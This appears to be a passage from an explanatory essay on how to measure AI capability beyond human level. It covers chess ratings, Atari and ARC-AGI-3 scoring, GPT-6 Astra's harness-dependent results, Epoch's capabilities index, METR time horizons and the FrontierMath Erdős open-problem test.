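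| Universal | The right answer never depended on people | Predicting whether a patient will develop brain cancer |

So his complaint does not rule out every test of abilities above human level, but it is still relevant. A 2026 article in *Science* argues that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of superintelligence, according to a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

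### Chess ratings

In chess, the rules decide who has won, so nobody has to label the right answer. The usual rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and players who do worse lose them.

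The highest official chess rating that a person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Engine rating lists put the strongest engines at around 3,600. The two figures come from different groups of players, since engines mostly play one another, and a rating only has meaning within its group. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. The gap of about 700 points is therefore only a rough guide, but if it were accurate, Carlsen at his peak would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of the strongest engines.

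Matches against people support the same ranking. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, 4–1 in 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

Perfect play sets a ceiling on ratings. If an engine draws 95% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. As engines approach perfect play, they draw more often and their ratings get closer together, but this happens far above human level.

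A chess engine playing at full strength would fail an imitation test, because a judge could check its moves against another strong engine's and find that they match more closely than a human's would. Chess websites use this comparison to catch cheats.

Hernández-Orallo's criticism barely applies here, because people are only players in the rating system, which would work the same way without them. But a chess rating measures only chess skill, so researchers who want to make a broader claim use collections of games.

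### Atari and the choice of baseline

Points in one video game are not comparable with points in another. Researchers who test programs on old Atari games usually convert them to a human-normalised score:

(program's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points).

On Atari games, random play scores 0% and the human baseline scores 100%, but a program can score well above that. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set.

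That baseline was weak because it came from a professional games tester with limited practice, not from the best players. In 2019, before Agent57 appeared, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed using human world records instead and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be inaccurate.

Hernández-Orallo's figures for Pac-Man show how much the choice of human baseline can matter. The average human player scores about 15,693 points and the best about 266,330. A program that scored 150,000 would have nearly ten times the average score but only 56% of the best. The Hybrid Reward Architecture program reached the game's maximum of 999,990, which is above both human scores.

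The program's Pac-Man score is nearly four times the best human score, but Hernández-Orallo calls this ratio meaningless because the scale of points is arbitrary. He is right about the ratio. If the game displayed the square root of every score, the ratio would fall from 3.8 to 1.9. But the program would still have the higher score, so we can still say that it outplayed people at Pac-Man.

A program's mean score across games can be above human level even if it does worse than humans in most of them. For example, a program that scored 64 times the human baseline in one game and zero in the other 56 would have a mean of 112% of the baseline. For this reason, researchers often report the median, which would be zero in this example.

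Newer suites use the same method with a different human baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a study of how models reason about interactive worlds, uses a suite called AI GameStore and scales the points in each game so that the median human scores 100. A system that scores 120 on a game has beaten the median human, though perhaps not a practised player.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a system

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a set of games based on his view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or choosing a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win.

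The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level. A system may reason for as long as it likes between actions at no cost to its score. For each level, the Foundation lines up the first-time players who finished it, from fewest actions to most, and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. The system's score for that level is

(baseline actions / system's actions)².

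A system that takes as many actions as the baseline gets 100%, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score on each level at 115%. If the baseline is 100 actions, a system reaches that cap by finishing in 93, and finishing in 20 would not raise its score. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.) Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed 100% even if the system scores 115% on every level. The total is the average over games, so it cannot exceed 100% either.

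The extra 15% can only offset lower scores on other levels. In a five-level game where the fifth level counts for a third of the score, a system that scores 115% on each of the first four can take 19% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100% for the game. ARC Prize's description of 100% as matching or surpassing human efficiency on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

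The total score therefore has a ceiling, but calling it "human level" is misleading because the baseline leaves out people who never finished a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. A system that finishes every game at the baseline pace does better than a typical participant, who would often get stuck.

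ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. According to The Decoder's March article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the figures for people and machines are not on the same scale.

The Foundation used to base its baseline on the second-best player on each level, which was harder to beat, and capped the score for each level at 100%. It switched to the middle player because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that others could not match by reasoning well.

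### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored 0.50%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private to limit the chance that a model has practised them.

The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

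The features help older models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used Sol's score from the Standard harness.

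The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. But there is a good case for using the adapter to compare Astra with people. Every human participant could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, and a model can't if the harness discards its reasoning.

A score of 62.7% is below the human baseline, but the average participant also falls below it and often fails to finish, so the score alone doesn't show whether the system or the average participant did better. On the adapter, the scores are too close to the ceiling to show how far ahead Astra is, so the number of actions is more useful. At its maximum reasoning effort, where it scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A level finished in about half the baseline number of actions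 would score over 400% if ARC Prize did not cap level scores.

This is good evidence that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than people do, but not that it learns them with less effort. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize says the result does not make Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

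ARC-AGI-3 also can't show that a system solves problems people can't, because the Foundation includes only games that people have solved. A system can beat people on this test only by learning the same games faster.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases.

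According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index in September 2026, at 166. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The index is not capped at a human score, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models improve. However, it could not distinguish between models if they all scored 100% on every benchmark.

These numbers do not show where people fall on the scale. To find out, someone would have to give people the same benchmarks under comparable conditions, and even then a single score might describe them poorly. In an invented example, a group of people scores 50% on a test of specialist knowledge with difficulty 150, and 60% on a set of puzzles with difficulty 165. If each point of capability above a benchmark's difficulty multiplies the odds of success by 1.22, the first result puts the group at 150 and the second at 167. Astra, at 166,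 would rank above the group on the first result and below it on the second.

How models rank already depends on which benchmarks the index includes. On Epoch's mathematics version of the index, Astra has a record score of 170. On the software engineering version, Astra scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Choosing benchmarks for the index raises the same difficulty as choosing how to weight environments in a measure of universal intelligence.

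### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to a model's results on the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

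Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 1.8. It then has a 36% chance on a task that takes people eight hours, and 76% on one that takes them an hour. The model's own working time doesn't affect the result, even if it finishes the eight-hour task in ten minutes.

A model's time horizon is measured in human working time, but a long horizon alone does not show that the model is above human level. If experts finish 60% of the ten-hour tasks they attempt, a model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours finishes fewer. Ranking the model above the experts requires knowing the experts' success rate on the same tasks, counting failed attempts.

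METR's scale has no fixed top, but METR runs out of long tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, METR has to extend the curve past the longest one, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks means paying experts for days or weeks to do each one. A task that no person can finish has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on this scale or on Romero and colleagues'.

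### Problems that nobody has solved

Another approach is to test systems on problems that people have tried and failed to solve. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses these conjectures as a test.

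Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The system must prove the conjecture or its negation. A separate program then checks that the proof establishes exactly the right statement and uses only permitted assumptions. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and the proof doesn't have to resemble a person's.

Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of reaching all five solutions at over $220,000.

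One of the extra solutions settles a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. The question concerns sets of *n* whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 are such sets, and the second has a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether *N* must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose numbers are all below that fraction of 2^*n*.

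Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. These solutions don't count toward any model's score, because the test fixes the budget and reports every failure, while a company may announce only its successes.

Astra's 3% on this list can't show that it is a better mathematician than humans overall. Human mathematicians had a score of zero when Bloom made the list, because Bloom left out every problem that people had already solved. A list of one party's failures favors the other. Suppose two equally good students each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 30 questions that the first student got wrong, the first scores zero and the second about 21.

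Astra did prove things no person had proved, but how far this puts it beyond human ability depends on how hard people had tried. Bloom has criticised earlier claims about Erdős problems because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He chose this list partly to avoid such problems, and most of those on it have had a lot of attention for decades. He and Adamczewski still acknowledge that some may have surprisingly simple solutions.

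A low score is harder to interpret, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version. The test also can't rank the four models that scored zero, though they may differ greatly in ability.

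The list also gets shorter for newer models as conjectures are solved. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch expects to compare them only on conjectures that were still open when their training ended. With 17 solved, a model trained after October would have 51 left.

### Who can set and check harder questions?

Hernández-Orallo describes another obstacle, which he calls the "cognitive-judge problem". A tester has to write questions and verify the answers, and either task may require as much ability as answering the questions. For example, people struggle to compose a chess position that a modern engine can't solve. If only people can write the questions and check the answers, a test may be unable to measure ability above human level, even if its score has no upper limit.

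The obstacle is smaller when answers are easy to check. In chess, a system can play against another strong engine, and the rules determine who wins. Erdős's problems are questions that people could ask but couldn't answer, and a program checks the proofs. For the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a program written for each problem tests proposed solutions instead. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that most research problems don't fit that format, because they ask for a general proof rather than an object that a program can test.

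For tasks harder to check, Hernández-Orallo proposes replacing the human judge with a machine that learns during the test. Like the anytime test he designed with Dowe, the machine would adapt the difficulty, in this case by looking for questions that the system has about an even chance of getting right. This could remove human limits on setting questions, provided something other than the judge's opinion determines which answers are right.

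There is no such check for a translated poem. Hernández-Orallo says that a good translation has to affect its readers as the original affects its own readers. A machine judge might predict those effects better than a human critic, but people's reactions would still determine whether its predictions were right.
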